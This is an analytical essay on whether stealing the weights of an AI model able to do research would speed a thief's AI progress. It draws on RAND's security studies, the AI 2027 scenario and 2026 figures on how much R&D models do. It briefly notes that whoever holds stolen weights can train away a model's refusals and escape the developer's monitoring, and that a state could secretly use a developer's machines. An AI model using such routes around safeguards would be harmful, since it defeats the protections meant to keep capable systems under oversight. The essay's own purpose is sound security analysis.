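# Automated AI researchers and the theft of model weights

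## Model weights, algorithmic insights and what a thief gains from each

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on their own machines, so the weights of the most capable models are an obvious target for theft. A thief can also steal the techniques that made a model good or cheap to build, which security researchers call algorithmic insights. As long as people do the research, stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while stolen insights help the thief build many. Some forecasters argue that this difference will shrink once there are automated AI researchers, models that can do much of the work of finding and testing new algorithmic insights with little or no human help. A thief who copied such a model could use it to do research.

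### Training a model and running it

Today's leading models are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of small processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain, with information flowing from one layer to the next. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. At the start of training, the weights are more or less random and the model's output is noise. The training program then gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. After an enormous number of corrections, the model predicts well. Nobody writes down the rules it uses, and whatever it has learned about grammar, chemistry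 or programming is stored in the weights.

This long first phase is pretraining. In post-training, the developer trains the pretrained model further, usually at far lower cost, so that it follows instructions or solves problems more reliably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while working on an answer, rather than from larger models alone. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

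Inference is the process of running a finished model, and inference compute is the computing power it uses. The model processes a question and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights do not change during inference. Most people who use a leading model have only query access, meaning they send text to the provider's servers and get text back, while the weights stay with the provider. Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can get these open-weight models without stealing them.

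*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights file is a tempting target because it embodies everything expensive that went into the model. For OpenAI's GPT-4, that meant thousands of years of processor time, a reported $78 million in training costs and, by rumour, more than ten terabytes of training data. Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million to train. A thief who copies the file avoids all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network, and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the file. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), so the money reported for training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. That price dates from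 when models mostly answered straight away. Newer models that work through many intermediate steps cost more per answer, but making a model still costs far more than using it.

The thief also escapes the developer's controls, as Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND study, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). A provider can monitor customers' requests to its own model but not requests to a copy on someone else's servers. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing. Nevo conceded that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning to run a stolen model, but he thought this was minor compared with the cost of producing the weights.

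Developers also need computing power to find out how to build better models. A researcher with an idea for a new training method has to test it, mostly by training models with and without the change and comparing them. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, and developers seldom report it separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the compute cost of the final training run for its V3 model at $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), RAND's sequel to its study of weights, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out that analysts have estimated the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The gap between the two figures shows how little of a developer's spending a headline training cost can cover, but it does not measure experiment compute, because the hardware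 also serves customers and later models.

### Algorithmic insights

When such experiments go well, they produce algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's performance or efficiency, or makes it easier to deploy. The definition includes both the idea and the practical knowledge of how to implement it. It excludes data, computing power, the weights themselves and general knowledge that is already public. They distinguish three kinds of insight, according to the stage of a model's life at which the improvement comes.

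Training insights change what a developer trains or how. One well-known example, associated with Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is the finding that many developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. For a fixed amount of compute, a smaller model trained on more text does better. This finding can be stated in one sentence, and it changed how laboratories planned their most expensive training runs.

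Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Much of the difference between a raw text predictor and a usable assistant comes from this step.

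Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than if the large model wrote them one by one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halved the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of $2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$ a year, which they round to three. After two years, or three halvings, a developer still using the old methods would need about eight times the compute to get the same result. However, laboratories published many of their best ideas in that period, so the estimate measures the value of new methods in general and doesn't show how much of that value comes from any one company's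 secrets today.

### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer must protect either asset depends on who is trying to take it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched a security level to each. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
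| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less money but already has access |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
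| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says only that a system at level 5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. The 2026 study keeps the same five classes of attacker and adds a parallel set of levels for insights, which are harder to protect because some can be passed on in a short conversation. A company can protect the two assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

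### What each theft gives the thief

The same study compares what a thief gains from model weights and from algorithmic insights. With stolen weights, the thief can immediately run the model and adapt it to a purpose without doing any research. An algorithmic insight becomes useful later, when the thief builds new models. The thief can apply a more efficient architecture or a better way of preparing data to successive generations of models and fit it to their own hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that insights amount to the capacity to build frontier AI, while weights only let the thief use one instance of it, and that this makes certain insights in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

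Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a rival had obtained the core techniques before researchers described them publicly in 2017, it would have had no new model to run, but it could have made every large language model it later trained much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded with each generation. If it had stolen a leading 2017 model instead, that model would have been obsolete by the time the method proved useful for language models. This example relies on hindsight. The 2017 paper tested the method on video games and simulated robots, and its importance for language models became clear only years later, so a thief at the time would have needed unusual foresight or patience.

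Algorithmic insights also lose value over time, because a better technique may replace a stolen one or another laboratory may discover the same thing independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. The two assets also overlap, since a thief who studies a set of weights can learn some of the methods used to produce them.

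The value of a stolen algorithmic insight depends far more on the thief's resources than the value of stolen weights does. A training recipe is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Such a thief might sell the recipe to a better-equipped buyer or use it to fill one particular gap, but could not turn it into a frontier model.

DeepSeek's history illustrates how better algorithms can make a limited supply of chips go further without removing the limit. On several benchmarks its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones despite reportedly using about a tenth of the compute and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit at least part of that to algorithmic innovation, including distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, an article in the newsletter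 Transformer, reported leaked remarks in which the company's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. The remarks are second-hand, and a chief executive talking to investors has reasons to stress what he lacks. If the remarks are accurate, one of the most inventive laboratories outside the United States could get only 8 per cent of the Huawei chips it wanted, and stealing algorithmic insights would not have made up the shortfall.

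RAND compares the kinds of advantage a thief gains from a stolen model and a stolen method, but says it does not try to quantify the impact of particular thefts. Its reasoning seems sound for the models of the past few years, because a thief who ran a stolen chatbot got text, code and answers from it but had to find better ways of building AI elsewhere.

The value of stolen weights to a thief depends on what the model can do. A model that could propose new training methods, run the experiments and keep what worked would supply algorithmic insights to anyone who had its weights and enough compute to run it and test its ideas. Stealing such a model might therefore give the thief the capacity to build frontier AI, as well as the model itself.

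## The argument and its five premises

The idea that a stolen model could do research for the thief comes from forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early version in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Later writers added numerical estimates. None of them spelled out everything the idea assumes, and people have drawn different conclusions from it.

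### How the argument developed

Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories had to protect both their weights and their insights, which he called algorithmic secrets, but that the insights needed the strictest protection years earlier. Stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not do much for China, he wrote, because the model was not powerful enough, but researchers in San Francisco were already working out the techniques for much stronger models. He expected developers to run short of text to train on, and thought the methods for getting past that limit would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. He still wanted work on weight security to start at once, because he thought defences that could stop a state would take years to build.

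Aschenbrenner nevertheless worried most that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which models speed up AI research and the research produces better models. He thought the stolen weights would be all China needed to automate its own research, so even a large American lead would vanish. Both countries would then race through the explosion with no time for safety precautions. He did not estimate how much the theft would speed up China's research.

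In *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, an invented American company called OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1 in its own research by early 2026. OpenBrain's executives realise that security has become more important, because China could increase its research speed by nearly 50 per cent if it stole Agent-1's weights. A year earlier, the worst case had been a leak of algorithmic secrets.

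The 50 per cent matches OpenBrain's own gain. With Agent-1's help, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI, which "AI 2027" calls a progress multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so doubling the speed of programming would not by itself give a multiplier of 2. It counts only better algorithms, which "AI 2027" takes to be about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more compute.

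In a footnote to the sentence about China, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors discuss secrecy but do not derive the figure. Safety researchers have long worried that companies would use models internally to speed up AI research while outsiders struggled to keep up. OpenBrain treats this worry as a reason to tell the public less, and a gap opens between its internal and public models. That gap matters to a thief, who cannot rent a model that the developer keeps to itself, but it does not explain why China would gain nearly as much from Agent-1 as OpenBrain does. The most natural reading is that Kokotajlo and his co-authors applied the developer's multiplier to the thief with a small discount. They describe their forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the later ones, but the 50 per cent figure is still an assumption in a story.

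Banerjee makes a similar assumption with a larger number in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written. He imagines that OpenAI is using a future GPT-8 internally and that it makes the company's research five times faster. Attackers who stole the model could speed up their own research fivefold, and a country that was behind could leapfrog its rivals. He says a model that did not speed up research might not be as valuable to steal. But he also argues that attackers would learn little about AI research from weights alone, because weights reveal a model's architecture "but not much else".

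### Weights as a store of insights and as a source of them

Banerjee's two claims are compatible because weights can provide algorithmic insights in two ways. They can contain insights the developer has already found, which a thief might recover by examining the file or questioning the model. They can also be a source of new insights if the model can do research.

The weights of most models probably hold few of the developer's secrets beyond the architecture. Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on internal company documents and models that keep learning while in use. A thief might get trade secrets out of such a model just by asking it. A reader who commented on the post doubted that current models' training data includes the methods used to train them, and thought a thief might fail to extract such secrets even from a version taken before post-training. The same reader thought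 the weights file itself might reveal more than Banerjee allowed, including something about the training data. Neither of them tested this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take the possibility that a model could leak secrets from its training data seriously enough to list controls on using algorithmic insights as training data, starting at security level 2.

A model trained entirely on public text could be a valuable source of insights without containing any secrets, if it were good at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Conversely, a small model trained on a company's research notes might reproduce every secret in them but never produce a useful idea of its own. Research ability and secrets can reinforce each other, because a capable model that already contained the developer's unpublished methods could start from those instead of rediscovering them.

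The argument about automated researchers is that a stolen model could be a source of new training recipes. If thieves could extract old recipes from the model, that would be a reason to guard the weights, but it would not show that the model could find new ones. Several other things would have to be true for the model to do that.

### The five premises

Aschenbrenner, Banerjee and *AI 2027* all rely on some version of these premises:

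1. Models produce much of the new algorithmic insight.
2. The ability to produce it travels with the weights.
3. The thief has enough compute to use that ability.
4. The stolen model yields enough before better models overtake it.
5. No easier route gives the thief the same benefit.

All five premises are matters of degree. A model can do most of the working hours in a laboratory while people still have most of the ideas. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's second research model, Agent-2, is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering (designing and implementing experiments). Its research taste, the judgement about what to study and which experiments to run, only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Its successor, Agent-3, programs better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Even so, algorithmic progress is only four times faster,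 because other parts of the research become bottlenecks. A thief who stole a model like these would still need good scientists to direct it.

So it matters what a claimed speed-up measures. A commenter on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "10x AI R&D" can mean that progress is ten times faster or that ten times as much labour goes into research. If something other than labour limits progress, ten times the labour could speed up the thief's research by much less than ten times.

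The ability to do research may also depend on things the thief does not take. Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that weights are the centre of an AI system but not the whole of it. The system can also include tools and methods for getting better answers by making the model work longer on a problem. A developer has its own code, records of failed experiments and staff who have learned what the model does badly. In *AI 2027*, every OpenBrain researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. If a multiplier of 3 comes partly from those managers, a thief who copies the weights gets only part of it. The thief may be able to rebuild the rest, especially with a capable model's help, but that takes time.

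The thief needs both inference compute and experiment compute, and the forecasts differ on how much it would have. Aschenbrenner thought China might well outbuild the United States in data centres. In *AI 2027*, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company has half as much compute as OpenBrain when China steals a research model. *AI 2027* supposes that the stolen model eases the shortage. In the scenario, much of the Chinese project's difficulty comes from making older and mismatched chips work together, and within about a month the model helps it use its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do. A good model could plausibly do this kind of engineering, although better software would not supply the missing chips.

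A country with no serious AI project would be in a worse position. Russian spies in the scenario routinely steal algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little use from them because it has no notable AGI project of its own. Russia would have much the same problem with a stolen research model. It could use the model for other purposes, such as hacking, but could not test many new training methods without a large supply of chips.

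The developer keeps improving the original model after a theft, whatever the thief does with the copy. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect to get perhaps one chance to steal a model, because OpenBrain will notice a theft and tighten its security, so they have to decide whether to take Agent-1 or wait for a better model. By January 2027 the latest Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress and Agent-2 can triple it, so a thief who moves early gets the weaker model.

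Aschenbrenner would reply that a true automated researcher can build its own successor, so the thief needs only one theft. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, also expects a lead in research speed to compound. But the developer's progress would compound too, and the developer may have a head start and more chips. If the stolen model can only assist human researchers, its value is easier to bound, because the thief benefits only until it can get an equally good model another way.

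The thief may be able to do so without stealing anything, by paying to use the developer's model, training a copy on its answers, hiring people who know how to build it or downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public in early 2026, while its executives are worrying about losing the weights. Chinese researchers who could get access to the public version would already have some of the 50 per cent. Banerjee avoids this problem by choosing an unreleased model for his example. He also observes that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the leading weights add little for a buyer.

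A foreign state could also use the model without stealing the weights. The LessWrong commenter warned of unauthorised internal usage, in which the state secretly does its own research with the model on the developer's machines. The state would not need to copy a huge file or find the chips to run the model, but it would risk being noticed if it used a large amount of the developer's compute.

Stealing a model's weights speeds up the thief's research if the model can produce insights, that ability comes with the weights, and the thief has the chips to run it. The longer the model stays ahead, the more research the thief gets from the speedup. Less of that research is due to the theft if the thief could have got the same help another way. If a rival could get it through paid access, for example, automated research could still erase a developer's lead, but securing the weights would do little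 to prevent that.

### Three different conclusions

Writers on security often treat three different conclusions as interchangeable. The weakest is that weights become more valuable to a thief than they used to be. A stronger one is that weights become more valuable than algorithmic insights. The third is that developers should put their next unit of security effort into protecting weights.

If the five premises hold, they establish the weakest conclusion. Banerjee's example needs nothing stronger, and *AI 2027* states nothing stronger outright, though the contrast with leaked secrets suggests more. Companies have begun to act on a similar conclusion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, recommends a level of security for a model's weights when the model reaches a critical level of ability in machine-learning research.

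Automation affects the value of both weights and insights, so the claim that weights are worth more requires comparing the two. A developer whose models find new methods faster has more methods to steal each month. A thief may want both assets, because a stolen research model can build on stolen methods. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the secrets already. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence collects OpenBrain's insights for years before it steals a model.

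Stolen weights can become more valuable without becoming more valuable than stolen insights. Suppose, as an invented example, that we measure a theft by the months of work it saves the thief. Before automation, stolen weights save two months and stolen insights save twelve. Once models start doing research, stolen weights save six months and insights still save twelve. Weights have then tripled in value but are still worth only half as much as insights.

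Suppose the developer has $10 million to spend on security. Spending it on protecting weights lowers the chance of losing them by 5 percentage points, which on average denies the thief $0.05 \times 6 = 0.3$ months. Spending it on protecting insights lowers the chance of losing those by 10 percentage points, which on average denies the thief $0.10 \times 12 = 1.2$ months. The money should go to insights, even though weights have become much more valuable.

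Changing one number reverses the advice. If insights are so hard to protect that $10 million lowers the risk by only 1 point, spending on them denies the thief 0.12 months, and the developer should protect its weights instead. Weights are still worth only half as much as insights in this case, but they are easier to defend.

Brundage argues for securing weights on the grounds that they are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. He expects that protecting a large share of the secrets would cost too much, because they leak so easily in conversation. Weights fill terabytes, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly, even inside the company, so a developer can let people use a model while limiting what leaves the data centre. Brundage thinks it matters who has the most capable weights, but his argument does not require them to be worth more than the methods behind them. Dean agrees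 that secrets are harder to defend. He says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, although his figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of about two billion.

Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about protecting insights. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them closely. He cited quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people there told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out a firm's edge. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because an AI laboratory may have to keep its secrets from a foreign intelligence service as well as competitors.

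The two options also overlap more than the example suggests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat adequate security for the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights behind them, and they add further measures for the insights themselves. Some of the money spent on weights therefore protects both.

The right order may also change over time, so Aschenbrenner and the LessWrong commenter could both be right. Aschenbrenner put insights first in 2024, when he thought the models were not yet worth much to a rival state. The commenter put weights first, but was considering what a developer should do once AI had sped up research tenfold. Equally strong protection for insights and against unauthorised internal usage would follow soon afterwards.

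The commenter wanted weights secured well enough that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal them would have only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success over two years. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an attack for that long, and that companies would never accept the isolation required. If that is right, extra spending on security might do little to protect weights from the most capable states, even if weights became the most valuable thing a developer owns.

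## How much AI research models do in 2026

The first premise is that models produce much of the new algorithmic insight. Developers released a good deal of relevant data in 2026, but most of it measures how much work models do rather than how many insights they produce.

AI research involves four kinds of work: writing code, running an experiment that someone has specified, choosing what to study, and producing an insight that improves the next model. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if it saw the easy texts first. Sorting the texts takes code. Training one model on the sorted texts and another on the same texts in random order is an experiment, and anyone who knows what to compare can run it. But someone must first decide that the order of the texts is more worth testing than the other things the team could test with the same chips. If the model trained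 on the sorted texts learns more, and the advantage holds at a larger scale, the team has an algorithmic insight for its next model.

A model can give a thief insights only if it can choose promising questions or find improvements, as well as write code and run experiments. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude developer Anthropic, describes a similar progression among the company's employees. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and design the approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

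### Writing code and running experiments

According to Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's products and systems by May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, a roughly eightfold rise in the lines of code merged per engineer per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

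Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a program can be longer than it needs to be and someone still has to check it. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part.

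OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from 6 September, reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents are models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor. Before June, their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. Agent hours and researcher hours are not equivalent, since an agent can spend an hour repeating a mistake. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

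In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the data begin in January 2025. The number rose as researchers used more coding agents, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Agents also seem to have taken over some troubleshooting. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

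### How much people still direct the work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 by the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3, "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement.

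Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated under close direction in roughly two-thirds of the work. None of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledged that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that laboratories share no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Written records could also bias the ratings, because agents log everything they do, while researchers may settle an approach in conversation and write down little of it. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the ratings, since Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access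 comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

The index counts an agent as leading a task whether it cleans up a data pipeline or finds a better training method from a one-line request, so even an accurate index would not measure the share of insights that come from Claude. A company could reach 26 per cent by automating the most routine quarter of its work.

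OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents produced more in every category in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. OpenAI measured output in tokens, which probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may fill thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

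OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include the most open-ended ones. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the success rates cover only the tasks they were willing to give to an agent.

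OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human direction, so the claim is consistent with the frequent interventions. It also requires someone else to define the task.

### Choosing what to study

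*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, gave agents much less direction. It used the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted from earlier data.

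Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1.

The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistical matters, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Beforehand, 11 of the researchers' collaborators had answered a question about this, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

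The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and both reviewers said these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents made poor decisions about how to pursue them. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on tables tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

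Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. None of the roughly fifteen rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when a good researcher might have started again. They were short of what *AI 2027* calls research taste. More money would not have helped, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

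Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. The result does not seem specific to one model, since repeating one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

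Other evidence is more favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic of research decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings relative to human ones. But a promising proposal can fail when tested, and making one good decision is much easier than making good decisions for a week. The agents in the NeurIPS test also began with sensible hypotheses.

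### Finding better methods

Models do much better when somebody gives them a number to improve. An agent can change the training code, run it, keep the change if the score goes up and try again. It needs little research taste, because it can use the score to choose between ideas. Kirgis and colleagues list several such experiments in which agents beat expert humans, including one on training small GPT-2-level language models as fast as possible and one on using a weak model to train a stronger one. Developers report a similar pattern in their system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

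A faster training method is an algorithmic insight even if a person chose the target. This matters for theft because a thief with a few good scientists could have them choose targets and leave the search to the stolen model. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-specified scores. If most of it consists of raising scores, the failures in their test are less important than they look.

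At least one developer has used a method found by a model to build its own models. In AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google said that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, and that using it cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. The gain was small, and people had chosen the problem.

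In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks of work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this. The help was useful, but this case is harder to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol may have applied methods that OpenAI's staff already knew.

Models have probably discovered more than the public examples show. A developer has good reason to keep a valuable training method secret, whether a model or an employee discovered it.

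There are also reasons to think that this kind of search gives diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of training more than others, which would produce spurts of progress. Some parts have a low ceiling. If the code that runs on the chips already gets 50 per cent of the performance the hardware allows, no amount of search can more than double it. Improving one part also makes the others matter more. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the efficiencies of two processes that training requires. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency $A$ is given by

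$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

Suppose each of the two processes costs one unit at first, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if AI made that process free, training would be only twice as efficient, and further gains would have to come from the other process.

### Whether AI progress feeds on itself

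The usual way to measure how much AI speeds up research overall is to ask the people doing the research. In a survey for the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. A wider survey of technical workers in 2026 produced estimates between 1.4 and 2 times.

People may not be good at judging how much AI research models do. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reviewed the research section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers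 to such surveys. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure anyway, as a generous estimate, to find out whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. By this they mean that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They measure a model's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

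$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff and compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the first term is 1, meaning that each doubling of efficiency has taken a doubling of effort. The last term, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much better models get when algorithms improve. They put it at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score.

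The unknown is $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The loop sustains itself only if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ exceeds $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, as the next doubling of efficiency requires.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold benefit at the end. Spread over 16 points, that is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9 per cent a point. For the figure to be 15 per cent a point, research would have had to become more than nine times as productive. They conclude that progress is not currently self-sustaining, but that the loop appears to be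 getting stronger.

They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and plausible changes to its inputs change the result a lot. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 per cent a point, far below the threshold. But one of the estimates they list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that input changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent gain exceeds. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. An average over more than a year also hides recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to be worth more than the last. They also warn that a shortage of compute for experiments could weaken the loop.

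The first premise could hold without self-sustaining progress. If insights became harder to find at a fast enough rate, models could produce most of the new ones even as progress slowed. The calculation is more relevant to Aschenbrenner's claim that a thief needs to steal only once because the stolen model can build its own successor. If that loop is too weak to sustain itself at a leading developer, a thief with the same model cannot rely on it to keep accelerating either.

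### How far the first premise holds

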